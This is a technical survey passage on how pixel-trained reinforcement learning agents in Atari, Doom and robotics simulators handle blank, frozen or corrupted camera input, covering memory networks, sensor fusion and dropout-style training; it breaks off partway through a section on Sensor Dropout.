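# Robustness of deep reinforcement learning agents to degraded or missing visual input in 3D environments

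## How a pixel-trained agent sees, and the ways its input can fail

Robustness to degraded or missing visual input is an agent's ability to keep doing its task when the images it acts on go dark, stop updating or arrive damaged. These agents learn by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network starts with nearly random actions and uses rewards to learn to control a game character or robot directly from pixels. They act in 3D environments ranging from the shooter game Doom to simulated flats and real workbenches. Most train only on intact images, even though cameras can fail. Since 2015 researchers have tried four main remedies: giving the agent a memory, splitting or duplicating its input, training it with parts of the input removed, and having it predict what is missing.

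### Learning to act from pixels

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each time step and picks an action. The environment then moves on one step and returns a number, the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom* (Hafner, 2016), for example, the observation is the current game screen, the action is a key press, and the reward is 1 if the agent has just killed an enemy and 0 otherwise. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations, and any memory of earlier ones, into actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability.

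The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discounted total from time step t onwards is the return:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common setting in work on Doom, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from then on if it keeps following its policy. Some algorithms estimate values and pick the action with the highest estimate, some adjust the policy's probabilities directly, and many do both.

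A time step can span several video frames. Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) turned Doom into a research platform, *ViZDoom*, that lets a program learn from the screen image. The game runs at 35 frames a second, and their agents repeated each chosen action over a few skipped frames. In a simple shooting task, an agent that decided on every frame averaged 51.5 points, while one that skipped four frames between decisions averaged 82.2. Skipping frames also means that a single missing observation leaves the agent without new information for several frames.

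### A partial view, even from a perfect camera

Researchers usually describe such tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes. The environment has a true state, which in Doom includes the position and speed of every monster in every room. A transition rule determines how the state changes after each action, a reward rule determines what reward the agent receives, and an observation rule determines what the agent observes. If every observation revealed the whole state, the task would be an ordinary Markov decision process, and a good policy would need only the latest observation.

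A first-person view shows only part of the environment's state. Hafner lists the reasons for Doom. The agent looks only forwards, and its field of view covers a fraction of the world. Walls hide whatever is behind them. The image loses depth, so more than one arrangement of objects may fit the same picture. A single frame doesn't directly show speed or whether a medical kit in another room is still there. The agent can therefore need to turn different ways at two identical views of a corridor, depending on which room it has already searched. For a harder task, collecting medical kits in a maze, Kempka and colleagues gave their agent its last four observations at once as a crude memory.

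Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, point out that first-person navigation is partially observable even when the sensors work, and that sensor faults add to the problem. In their simulator, a robot crosses a maze 10 metres square, and the program places a rectangle on the map at the start of each episode. While the robot is inside the rectangle, every pixel of its camera image is black.

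The added loss of input differs in practice from ordinary occlusion. Walls hide things in a regular way, and the agent meets thousands of them in training and can walk around them. A dead camera hides everything at once, usually at a moment unrelated to the scene, and looking the other way does not help. (The rectangle in the maze is an exception, since the robot can drive out of it.) The same formal framework covers both, however, if the sensor's condition is added to the hidden state. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) takes this approach, and it suggests that memory, the usual remedy for ordinary partial observability, might also help with broken sensors.

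### What a black image does to a trained network

Training constrains a network's output only on images like those the agent saw, and a completely black frame is very different from a normal view of a room. If the software stores black as zeros, the first layer passes on only its bias terms, the constants added to each filter's output. A policy without memory will give the same action probabilities for every black frame, whatever is happening around the agent. Those probabilities are a by-product of training on other images, because the agent never received rewards for acting on black frames.

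An agent that loses its visual input may still succeed by luck. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) fed a driving agent only black images in a traffic simulator. It still completed some runs on straight roads, because the car kept moving forward and nothing was in the way. More often the result is bad, and agents that don't use images are affected too. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents drove a simulated racing car from numeric readings, and the experimenters blocked two of these readings, engine speed and position on the track, with a probability of 50 per cent. On one track, the neural network crashed after 21 metres. A short program, synthesised automatically for the same task, drove 1,976 metres, even though the experimenters had chosen those two readings because such programs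 depended on them.

Damaged input can hurt an agent's performance because the image is unfamiliar or because information is missing. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) helps to distinguish these two causes. The researchers trained agents in intact simulated flats to reach given coordinates using a camera and a position sensor, and the agents succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time. They then damaged the images and let the agents practise, with rewards, under each kind of damage for about 166,000 steps.

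| Damage to the image | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt or droplets on the lens | 33.6% | 91.8% |
| View narrowed from 79 to 39.5 degrees | 42.5% | 72.9% |
| Out of focus | 75.9% | 97.2% |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 96.5% |

Dirt, blur and cracks seem to have hurt the agent mostly because they were unfamiliar. The image still contained the information the agent needed, and a little practice was enough for it to learn to use it. Performance recovered much less when the view was narrowed, plausibly because half the viewing angle was missing, though longer practice might have closed more of the gap. A blackout is the extreme case because a black frame contains no information about where the walls are, so training can only teach the agent how to act without that information.

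### Kinds of failure

Ceccarelli and Secci examined each part of a vehicle camera, from the lens to the image-processing chip, and sorted the faults by whether they leave an altered image or no image at all. Water, an electrical overload or a dead processing chip can each leave no image. But a policy network needs an array of numbers at every step, so software has to supply one. Depending on that software, the same loose cable could cause a blackout or a freeze. A driver that writes zeros when the camera times out, the case that *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) considers, produces a blackout. A system that keeps supplying the last picture it received produces a freeze.

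Blackouts also have causes outside the electronics, such as a worker's hand over the lens or a lighting failure (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Blackout vs. Freeze*). A black frame is unusual and visibly empty, but a frozen frame is an ordinary picture that is out of date, so a policy without memory cannot tell it from a live one. The policy will choose an action suited to an earlier moment, and choose it again at the next step. In 2026 experiments with robot arms, blackouts did more harm in some cases and freezes in others. Which fault is worse seems to depend on the robot and on how long the fault lasts.

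Images can be altered in many ways. Noise, which cameras produce in poor light, changes pixels at random. Blur comes from bad focus or fast movement, and dirt or cracks spoil part of the frame. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tests navigation agents on eight such corruptions, including a black disc in the middle of the picture and a complete blackout that occurs with a fixed probability. *CAP* (2026), a training scheme for walking humanoid robots, orders depth-camera faults by size, from noise in single pixels to patches that imitate a dirty lens to failure of the whole frame.

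Neither the size of a corruption nor its effect on other vision systems reliably predicts how much it will harm an agent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that speckle noise cut accuracy on a standard image-recognition test from 69.8 to 7.8 per cent, more than any other corruption they tried. Their navigation agents still reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of attempts under the same noise. The corruption that hurt navigation most was dirt on the lens, which affected recognition less than speckle noise did.

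A fault can disable one or more input streams, which are separately processed channels of observation such as a camera, a crop of an image, or a laser scanner. Spare streams help only if they fail separately. *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) models this by letting each sensor switch between working and failed, along with each group of sensors that shares a power line or data bus. The agent receives a sensor's reading only when both the sensor and its group are working. A group-level fault, known as a common-cause failure, disables several streams at once. A Doom agent from 2018 uses two streams cut from one picture, so a fault that occurs before the cut can affect both.

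It also matters whether the policy receives a signal that input is missing. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues replaced each failed reading with zero and flagged the loss by giving the policy an extra row of ones and zeros marking which readings were real. Without the flag, a zero can be mistaken for a measurement. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), a dead road sensor and an empty lane both produced a queue length of zero.

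Ceccarelli and Secci consider entirely black or white frames easy to detect, although the lost picture can't be recovered. A frozen image is harder to detect because software must compare successive frames, and a parked robot facing a still scene may correctly receive almost the same picture twice. Results from experiments that flag missing input therefore apply well to a camera whose driver detects its own timeout, but much less well to a lens covered by a hand, because every component still reports that it is working.

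### The same loss in short gaps and long ones

Some losses of visual input are short. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations* (2019) lists slow preprocessing and mismatched sampling rates as causes, alongside outright malfunction. Other losses last longer, since a cut cable interrupts the input until someone repairs it. Yet the simplest way to simulate missing images is to drop each frame with a fixed probability, regardless of whether the previous frame was dropped.

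The same rate of frame loss can produce short or long gaps. If each frame is dropped independently with probability 0.5, each further decision has an even chance of ending a gap, so gaps last 1 / 0.5 = 2 decisions on average. If instead a camera that is working or failed stays that way with probability 0.95 from one decision to the next, the agent still loses half its frames over a long run, but gaps last 1 / 0.05 = 20 decisions on average. In Doom, with one decision every four game frames, that is 80 game frames or about 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.23 seconds for independent drops.

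The averages understate the difference. About one gap in a thousand lasts longer than 10 decisions under the coin, compared with 60 per cent under the two-state process. In a shooting game of 300 frames, or 75 decisions, the two-state process would leave roughly one game in ninety completely dark, which would essentially never happen with the coin. The two processes also require different skills. After a quarter of a second, the last good picture is still nearly right, so an agent could get by on remembering it. After two seconds or more, the monsters and the agent have moved, so the agent must have kept track of its own turns and steps to know where it is.

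Vogt-Lowell and colleagues offer some theory that seems to point the other way. For a policy that acts on current readings, and whose actions shift smoothly as those readings change, they prove a ceiling on the expected loss of return:

expected loss ≤ (L₁ L₂ / (1 − γ)) × Σᵢ (1 − uᵢ) hᵢ

Here uᵢ is the share of time that sensor i works and hᵢ is the average size of its reading. L₁ measures how sharply the policy's actions change with the observation, and L₂ measures how sharply the return changes with the action. Gaps in the sensor's readings affect this formula only through the share of time lost. Their length appears in a separate term, which widens the possible spread around the average.

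This offers limited reassurance, because two situations with the same upper bound on loss can have very different actual losses. The proof also assumes that a sensor's condition is statistically independent of the state of the world. That assumption is doubtful during a long outage, because a robot's position after two seconds of acting blind depends on the actions it took during that time. The accompanying experiments did not test long gaps. With the failure and recovery rates the researchers chose, a reading was missing about 39 per cent of the time, but a typical gap lasted only about 1.1 steps, compared with 1.6 if each reading had been dropped independently at the same overall rate.

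Other work has deliberately varied how long sensor failures last. The 2019 traffic-signal experiments used a two-state process for the road sensors and included settings with the same overall share of lost readings, about 16 per cent, but failures ten times as long. The 2020 study of real-world challenges varied both how likely a sensor was to stick or drop out and how long the fault lasted. According to the survey of earlier work in *MEMBOT* (2025), these studies were exceptions, and most others either assumed constant though noisy observations or left out persistent outages.

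### Scoring an agent that has lost its input

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, so Sobh and Darwish (2018), in *Robust Dual View Deep Agent*, rescaled them:

normalised score = (score under loss − untrained score) / (score with intact input − untrained score)

An agent that plays as well as ever scores 1, and one that plays no better than an untrained agent scores 0. They assumed that an agent receiving only black frames would act at random and so score 0. But a policy with one fixed set of action probabilities differs from a random one, and it could score above 0, like the car on the straight road, or below it.

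Subtracting the untrained score matters more in some tasks than in others. Jiang and colleagues use a simpler measure, which divides performance under each corruption by performance on intact input and averages the results. The two measures nearly agree when the task is to reach a distant goal, because an untrained agent almost never succeeds. They differ more in the medical-kit task of Kempka and colleagues, where standing still earned 284 points and the trained agent averaged about 1,300. If a blackout made that agent stand still, the simple ratio would be 22 per cent, while the normalised score, with standing still as the baseline, would be 0.

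Neither measure shows how good the agent was to begin with. Suppose that on a task where untrained agents score zero, one agent falls from 100 points to 60 when its camera fails and another falls from 50 to 40. The second has the better normalised score, 0.8 against 0.6, but the first earns more points with or without a working camera. A robustness figure should therefore be reported alongside the agent's clean performance.

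Neither measure shows how the agent behaves before it fails. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that their agents bumped into things more often when their images were damaged, and Suh and colleagues found that robot arms with similarly low success rates differed greatly in how hard and how often they struck their surroundings. In the driving tests of Ceccarelli and Secci, ranking the camera faults by success rate gave a different order from ranking them by collisions, mostly because some cars stopped and waited until time ran out, which counts as a failure just as a crash does.

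## 2015 to 2016: memory as the answer to a flickering screen

Researchers tried memory before the other remedies, first in 2D console games and then in 3D environments. An agent that remembers where things were and how they were moving can keep playing when the screen briefly goes black.

### The deep Q-network and its four screens

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned seven Atari 2600 games from the screen and the score. For each possible action a, the network outputs a Q-value, Q(o, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action after observation o and plays as well as possible from then on. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, but during training it sometimes acts at random to discover better moves.

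The network learns by making its estimates agree from one step to the next. After acting, the agent has a reward r and a new observation o′, which together give a better-informed estimate of what the action was worth:

y = r + γ × max Q(o′, a′), taking the best next action a′

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error (y − Q(o, a))². Because consecutive frames are nearly identical, they make poor training data, so the agent stores its experience in a replay memory and learns from random samples of it.

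All this assumes that the observation contains what the agent needs. A single screen of the tennis game Pong doesn't, because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Mnih and colleagues therefore stacked the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, into one input, so that the network's first layer could compare them and detect motion.

A stack of the last four screens gives an agent enough information for almost every Atari game. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, checked the 49 commonly used games and found none in which four screens left out anything important. But the console runs at 60 frames a second, so if the agent decides on every fourth frame, the stack covers only about a fifth of a second, and a black screen fills one of its four places just as a good one does.

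### Replacing one layer with a memory

Hausknecht and Stone made the deep recurrent Q-network, or DRQN, by changing a single layer of the DQN. In both networks, three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, reduce the input to 3,136 numbers. The DQN passes these to a fully connected layer of 512 units. The DRQN instead passes them to an LSTM of the same size and reads one screen at a time. A last layer outputs one Q-value for each of the console's 18 actions.

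An LSTM is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries an internal memory from one time step to the next. It updates each cell c of that memory by the rule

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

where g is the proposed new content, and f and i are gates with values between 0 and 1. The network computes all three from the current screen and its own previous output. When a black screen arrives, an f near 1 and an i near 0 would leave the memory as it was. That alone would not win at Pong, because the ball keeps moving in the dark. The network also has to learn to move its estimate of the ball forward.

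To train the memory, Hausknecht and Stone drew ten-step sequences from stored games, started each with an empty memory and passed the errors back through all ten steps. They measured 77 milliseconds for each backward pass, compared with 27 for a DQN with ten stacked screens. The recurrent network chose actions faster than the DQN, in 2.5 milliseconds rather than 9, because it had only one new screen to process. Giving the LSTM a stack of four screens did not improve its performance.

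### Blanking half the screens

Four screens reveal nearly everything in these games, so Hausknecht and Stone had to hide some of the screens. At each time step, they replaced the screen with zeros with probability 0.5. Each step was independent, as in the coin-flip described earlier, so gaps lasted two steps on average, or roughly an eighth of a second of play.

An agent needs at least two visible screens to work out the ball's velocity. When each screen has a 50 per cent chance of being blank, a stack of four contains fewer than two visible screens 31 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for a stack of ten. Hausknecht and Stone therefore gave a second DQN ten screens, the same number over which they trained the recurrent network.

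Pong scores range from −21 to 21. The recurrent network averaged 12.1, the ten-screen DQN averaged −9.9, and the four-screen DQN scored even lower. The ten-screen stack almost always held the information needed to infer motion, so the network probably had trouble learning to use it. A stack gives each screen position its own weights, so the network has to learn to infer motion from any of the 45 possible pairs of positions. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, whichever screens are missing.

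The advantage disappeared on the other games. The table gives average scores for agents that trained and played on flickering screens, and for separate agents that trained and played on intact ones.

| Game | Recurrent, flicker | Stack, flicker | Recurrent, intact | Stack, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 12.1 | −9.9 | – | – |
| Beam Rider | 618 | 1,686 | 3,269 | 6,923 |
| Asteroids | 1,032 | 1,010 | 1,020 | 1,070 |
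| Bowling | 65.5 | 57.3 | 62 | 72 |
| Centipede | 4,319 | 5,268 | 3,534 | 3,653 |
| Chopper Command | 1,330 | 1,450 | 2,070 | 1,460 |
| Double Dunk | −14 | −16.2 | −2 | −10 |
| Frostbite | 414 | 436 | 2,875 | 519 |
| Ice Hockey | −5.4 | −4.2 | −4.4 | −3.5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,739 | 1,824 | 2,048 | 2,363 |

With flicker, only two of the ten differences between the recurrent network and the frame-stacking network were statistically significant. The recurrent network scored higher in Pong and lower in Beam Rider. Hausknecht and Stone called Pong an outlier and concluded that recurrence has no systematic benefit over stacking frames.

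The intact scores help to explain why. The recurrent network was already much worse at Beam Rider with intact screens, so its poor result there is weak evidence of how well it copes with missing ones. On Asteroids, flicker made almost no difference to either agent, which suggests that neither had learned much that depended on a steady view. On Frostbite, the recurrent network learned to get past the first level reliably with intact screens, but its score fell by 86 per cent with flicker. The blank screens may have kept it from discovering the winning strategy at all, rather than from using a strategy it had already learned.

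Later benchmarks are designed to separate these effects. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) provides fully and partially observable versions of each Atari-style game, so researchers can isolate the effect of hiding information. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) uses tasks on which memory can improve results. Several of the ten flickering games would be doubtful choices by that standard.

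### What the memory held during a gap

Hausknecht and Stone took the Pong agents that had trained with half the screens blank and tested them at different blanking rates. The recurrent network improved steadily as more screens became visible, and played almost perfectly when all of them were visible. The ten-screen DQN peaked slightly above the visibility it had trained on and then declined, playing worse with every screen visible than with half of them blank.

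They also examined the LSTM's activity directly. The recurrent agent played ten games with flicker, and they then ran the same network over the same ten games with every screen visible. If the network was inferring the hidden game, its activity during a gap should have resembled its activity in the visible version. To measure this they computed a ratio:

loss ratio = distance from the activity with the screen visible / distance from the activity at the last visible screen

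A low ratio means that the activity changed during the gap, and in the right direction. The recurrent network had a lower ratio than the ten-screen DQN for every length of gap, but its two distances were roughly equal, so its activity only partly tracked the hidden game.

### Agents that had never seen a blank screen

In all the flicker results so far, the agents had trained with blank screens, but a camera fault usually affects an agent that has not. Hausknecht and Stone also tested this case, in the earliest direct measurement in this report of how unplanned input loss affects a pixel-trained agent. They took the best agents trained with intact screens on nine games, blanked the screens at various rates, and recorded the percentage of its original score that each agent kept.

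The recurrent agents kept more of their score than the non-recurrent ones at every rate of blanking, but both kinds lost a lot. The averages in Hausknecht and Stone's chart all lie between roughly 20 and 70 per cent of the original score, so the agents lost around 30 per cent or more even when only one screen in ten was missing. This is not very surprising, since the gates of an LSTM depend on the current screen, and these had not been trained on black screens.

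The ranking of the two agents is more trustworthy than the size of their losses, because the percentages are simple ratios that don't subtract an untrained agent's score. Double Dunk and Ice Hockey also had negative scores to begin with, and it isn't clear what a percentage of a negative score means.

### Remembering actions as well as images

The DRQN remembered what it had seen but received no record of what it had done. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, argued that this was a mistake, and the standard mathematics of partial observability supports them. An ideal agent keeps a belief b, a probability for every possible state of the world. After taking action a and receiving observation z, it updates the belief in each state s′:

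b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum uses the transition rule T and the action to predict which state the world is probably in now. The factor O then corrects the prediction by weighting each state by how likely the observation is in that state. A randomly blanked screen is equally likely in every state, so O is the same for all of them and cancels out. That leaves only the prediction, which depends on the action, so an agent that doesn't know whether it has just moved its paddle up or down has to spread its belief over both resulting positions.

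Zhu and colleagues themselves raise the objection that, if the policy is fixed and deterministic, the agent could in principle work out its past actions from its past observations. They reply that the network trains on only ten steps of history, which is too little to reconstruct those actions. Random exploration strengthens the reply, since no observation history determines an action that the agent picked at random.

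The ADRQN is a network that pairs each screen with the action that preceded it. The first version appended the action to the 3,136 image features as 18 numbers, a one for the chosen action and zeros for the rest. It performed badly, which the researchers attributed to the difference in length. Adding a small layer that expanded the action to 512 numbers solved the problem.

With intact screens, the action input made little difference. With half the screens blank, in training and in play, it sometimes made a large one:

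| Game | DRQN, intact | ADRQN, intact | DRQN, flicker | ADRQN, flicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 18.3 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Chopper Command | 1,790 | 1,648 | 1,090 | 1,608 |
| Asteroids | 984 | 1,025 | 871 | 1,040 |
| Double Dunk | −12.8 | −15.2 | −14.4 | −13.0 |
| Frostbite | 2,412 | 2,291 | 674 | 2,003 |

On Frostbite, where the player jumps between moving ice floes, the ADRQN kept 87 per cent of its score when the screen flickered, compared with 28 per cent for the DRQN. The gains on Asteroids and Double Dunk are small next to the variation between games. Zhu and colleagues also repeated the harder test, in which agents trained on intact screens were tested with flicker. All the networks' scores dropped sharply, though the ADRQN's dropped somewhat less than the others. Giving a network its own actions as input evidently doesn't teach it how to handle a black image.

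Scores on flickering Pong depend heavily on the implementation. The DRQN averaged 12.1 in the original experiments but 1.6 in Zhu and colleagues' version, and even their improved network scored below the original 12.1. In *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018) tested a version that also repeated some actions at random. A plain recurrent agent scored 6.3, while their own agent, which tracked 15 weighted guesses about the hidden state, scored 18.2. Their agent did significantly better than the plain one on five of ten games. However, when *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) used it and a DRQN as baselines, both trained unstably.

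*Discriminative Particle Filter Reinforcement Learning for Complex Partial Observations* (2020) described flicker as a simple form of partial observability and added random videos behind the games, so that an agent also had to pick out what mattered in the screens it received. The gaps between visible screens remained short in all this work, so a network that did well may never have needed to remember anything for as long as a second.

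### From flat screens to Doom

*ViZDoom*, the platform of Kempka and colleagues, gave researchers a first-person view, whereas Atari games show the whole playing field from outside. ViZDoom can render up to about 7,000 low-resolution frames a second on one processor core, and researchers can design their own maps, rewards and rules. Besides the screen image, it can supply the distance to every visible point. *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) describes later versions, which added labels for visible objects and an overhead map. Training can use this extra information even if the finished agent has to play from the screen alone.

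In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) began with a plain DRQN, which handled simple tasks but failed in a deathmatch, a free-for-all in which players score by killing each other. The agent fired constantly, relying on opponents to walk into its shots. It kept firing under a small penalty for using ammunition and never fired under a large one.

They suspected that the network couldn't reliably recognise enemies, so they changed the game engine to report whether an enemy was visible in each training frame and added a second output to the network to predict this. The prediction and the Q-values shared convolutional layers, and training reduced the errors of both together. The filters therefore had to learn what an enemy looks like, even if the rewards alone didn't teach them this. Within a few hours, the network detected enemies with 90 per cent accuracy.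 After 65 hours of training, the best agent with this signal made more than four kills per death, while the best without it made fewer than two.

Lample and Chaplot also changed how the memory was trained. In the original DRQN, each training sequence began with an empty memory, so the network estimated the first few Q-values from almost no history. Lample and Chaplot used the first four steps of each sequence only to fill the memory, and corrected the network's estimates on the next five.

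The complete agent had two networks. The recurrent one fought when an enemy was in view and there was ammunition left. Otherwise, a plain DQN that had learned to explore and collect items on a map without enemies took over. Against the game's built-in opponents, the agent made 5.1 kills per death, compared with 1.5 for a group of 20 human players. It took second place in both 2016 events of the Doom competitions, but Wydmuch and colleagues, who ran the competitions, thought that no entrant came close to human competence. Some of the agent's success there came from hard-coded crouching, which opponents that could not aim up or down struggled against.

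Wydmuch and colleagues saw little sign that the 2016 entrants used memory. The agents did not chase opponents who ran out of view. Lample and Chaplot's agent was unlikely to do so by design, because control passed to the exploring network as soon as the agent detected no enemy. In a blackout, the detector would probably find no enemy in the black frame, and the network with the LSTM would then lose control when its memory was most needed.

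Nobody appears to have checked at the time whether memory helped agents in 3D environments cope with degraded or missing images. Lample and Chaplot designed their agent for a limited view, and chose a wide screen format because it showed 108 degrees of the scene instead of 90. They tested it on unfamiliar maps but reported no test with blank, frozen or noisy images. They did use dropout, but this disables random units inside the network during training rather than removing its input.

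Two other Doom experiments from 2016 came closer to testing degraded visual input, but both left the screen images intact. After training their agents, Kempka and colleagues changed how many frames the agents skipped. An agent trained to decide on every frame lost 15.5 points when it had to repeat each action over ten skipped frames, while one trained to skip four lost only 5.7. *Playing Doom with SLAM-Augmented Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gave an agent an additional map of its surroundings and then added heavy noise to the positions on it. In the worst case, the agent learned to ignore the map and played as well as one that had never had it.

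Systematic tests with dropped frames in Doom came in 2018, with Sobh and Darwish's dual-view agent. Later tests placed recurrent agents in simulated mazes where whole zones had no camera input, so the gaps could last much longer than a flicker.

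## 2017: several sensors, switched off at random during training

Memory lets an agent act on what it saw before a gap. A second sensor can supply new information during the gap, which is one reason engineers give robots and vehicles more sensors than the task needs. But a policy trained with every sensor working is never rewarded for coping when one fails, so it can end up more fragile than a policy trained with a single sensor.

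### Three scanners, and a policy worse than random

*Sensor Fusion for Robot Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bohez, Verbelen and colleagues, 2017) describes a wheeled robot with an arm that had to drive up to a soda can in an arena of 1.8 by 2.7 metres and pick it up. The robot relied on three laser scanners, each measuring distances across a half-circle. One scanner sat on the robot and faced forwards. The other two stood in opposite corners of the arena and sent their readings over WiFi, so the robot could lose those readings at any time.

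The robot learned in a simulator with a DQN that chose among six movements and a pre-programmed grip. At each step (a tenth of a second), the reward was 0 if the can was exactly in place for the grip and fell towards −1 as the can got further from that position. A collision also gave a reward of −1.

Over 100 random starting positions, a policy trained with the forward scanner alone did much better than random actions, and policies with all three scanners did better still. The extra scanners helped most when the can began behind the robot, where the forward scanner could not detect it. Bohez and colleagues then removed the two remote scanners from one of the three-scanner policies. It did worse than random actions, scoring below 0 on the normalised scale, although the forward scanner still worked and was enough for the single-sensor policy.

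This probably happens for the same reason that a black frame is harmful, since the later layers had only received features built from three scanners. A robot that keeps repeating an unsuitable action may drive straight into a wall, while random movements partly cancel out.

Adding sensors can make a policy less reliable if the policy depends on all of them. Suppose that each sensor works 95 per cent of the time and that sensors fail independently. If a policy can manage with any one of three sensors, at least one will be working 99.99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.05³). If it needs all three, they will all be working only 86 per cent of the time (0.95³), compared with 95 per cent for a policy with a single sensor.

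Reichlin, Pacciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Uncertainty*, found this kind of dependence in a simulated robot arm trained by reinforcement learning to slide an object to a target. The arm received a colour image, a depth image and a point cloud (a set of measured positions in space). A policy that joined the three streams still achieved a return of 7.4 when the point cloud failed almost constantly. The return was −2.4 when the depth image failed instead, and 0.3 when the colour image failed, though the result for the colour image varied widely between training runs. The policy had learned to rely on both images but only slightly on the point cloud.

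A policy trained with an extra sensor can also perform worse than one trained without it. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (Rasool, Pack and Ahmed, 2026) showed this with simulated robot arms that learned from demonstrations rather than rewards. Some policies were trained with complete depth images, then tested with holes in about a sixth of the wrist camera's depth image, the rate measured on a real camera. With one of three image encoders, these policies succeeded 27 percentage points less often than policies trained and tested on colour alone. The gap was 14 points with another encoder, and too small to distinguish from chance with the third.

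### Where to join the streams

Fusion means combining several input streams in one network, and designs differ mainly in where the network combines them. In early fusion, the network stacks the raw readings like the colour channels of an image, and its first layer mixes them. In late fusion, each sensor has its own first layers, and the network joins the features these layers produce. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Robust RGB-D Object Recognition* (Eitel, Springenberg and colleagues, 2015) had used late fusion to recognise objects from colour and depth images.

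Bohez and colleagues tried two sizes of early fusion and three kinds of late fusion. The simplest late design places the features from all the scanners end to end, and another compresses this long list with a small extra layer. Their preferred design adds the features up:

h = max(0, f₀(o₀) + f₁(o₁) + f₂(o₂))

Here o₀ is the forward scanner's reading, o₁ and o₂ are those of the remote scanners, and each f stands for the corresponding scanner's own two convolutional layers. The max operation replaces negative totals with 0. Each scanner can thus raise or lower the total for any feature, and only features with positive totals are passed to the rest of the network.

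| Design | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Forward scanner only | 266,887 |
| Early fusion, small | 267,047 |
| Early fusion, large | 812,391 |
| Late fusion, end to end | 796,551 |
| Late fusion, compressed | 275,367 |
| Late fusion, summed | 272,263 |

By these counts, each extra scanner adds about 265,000 parameters if the network concatenates the features, and about 2,700 if it sums them. Bohez and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between early and late fusion, although the two largest networks did slightly better than the rest.

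In later work on perception, *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (2023) also found no systematic evidence that any one fusion method is the most robust. However, late fusion was among the easier methods to repair when a system performed badly after losing a signal.

The network that summed its features did worse than random actions, even though summing looks well suited to missing sensors. A dead scanner adds nothing to the sum, and the list of features keeps its length.

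### Learning to reproduce the full-input values

The remedy was a form of training with dropped inputs called DropPath. During training, the network multiplies the features of each remote scanner by a number m, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

h = max(0, f₀(o₀) + m₁ f₁(o₁) + m₂ f₂(o₂))

Bohez and colleagues never switched off the forward scanner during training, because a cable connects it to the robot and they assumed it would always work. The network therefore trains equally often with the forward scanner alone, with either remote scanner added, and with all three.

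Applying DropPath from the start of training did not work well. Bohez and colleagues don't explain why, but missing inputs could disturb both a DQN's estimates and its training targets, which depend partly on those estimates.

They split the training into two stages instead. The network first learned the task in the ordinary way, with all three scanners, for 1.5 million batches. The researchers kept a frozen copy of the result, with weights θ*, and went on training the network for another million batches with DropPath switched on. In this second stage, the network no longer learned from rewards. It learned to reproduce the frozen copy's values by reducing the squared error

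(Q(s, a; θ*) − Q(s, a; θ))²

The frozen copy always received data from all the scanners, while the network in training often did not. This turned the problem into ordinary supervised learning with fixed targets.

With only the forward scanner, the refined policy did about as well as the policy trained on that scanner alone, so losing the remote scanners now hurt it only by removing the information they had carried. With all three scanners, it still performed well, almost matching the original policy.

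However, the second stage gives the network no incentive to search for a can that its remaining sensors cannot detect. When several situations look identical to those sensors, the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average of the frozen copy's values across them. If the can is behind the robot and the remote scanners are off, the network averages over all the places where the can might be. It can learn to guess well this way, but the frozen copy could always detect the can, so its values include no benefit from turning round to look. The refined network also has no memory, so it could not keep track of where it had already looked.

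Bohez and colleagues offer little evidence from a real robot. When they moved their policies to the physical arena, the fixed grip often missed because the robot had to stop in exactly the right place, so they let the grip adjust to the latest scan. The robot's base also reflected the laser beams poorly, which left gaps in the remote scanners' readings that the software filled with zeros. They covered the base with masking tape and repeated the refinement with 2.5 per cent of individual beams dropped at random. They say the resulting policy was more robust to real scans, but their evidence is a video, and they give no success rate. They also don't report how often the real robot succeeded with a remote scanner switched off.

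### Sensor Dropout: drawing a subset

Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, applied a similar idea to a camera. Their agent drove a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, on a track without obstacles or other cars. It had three sensors:

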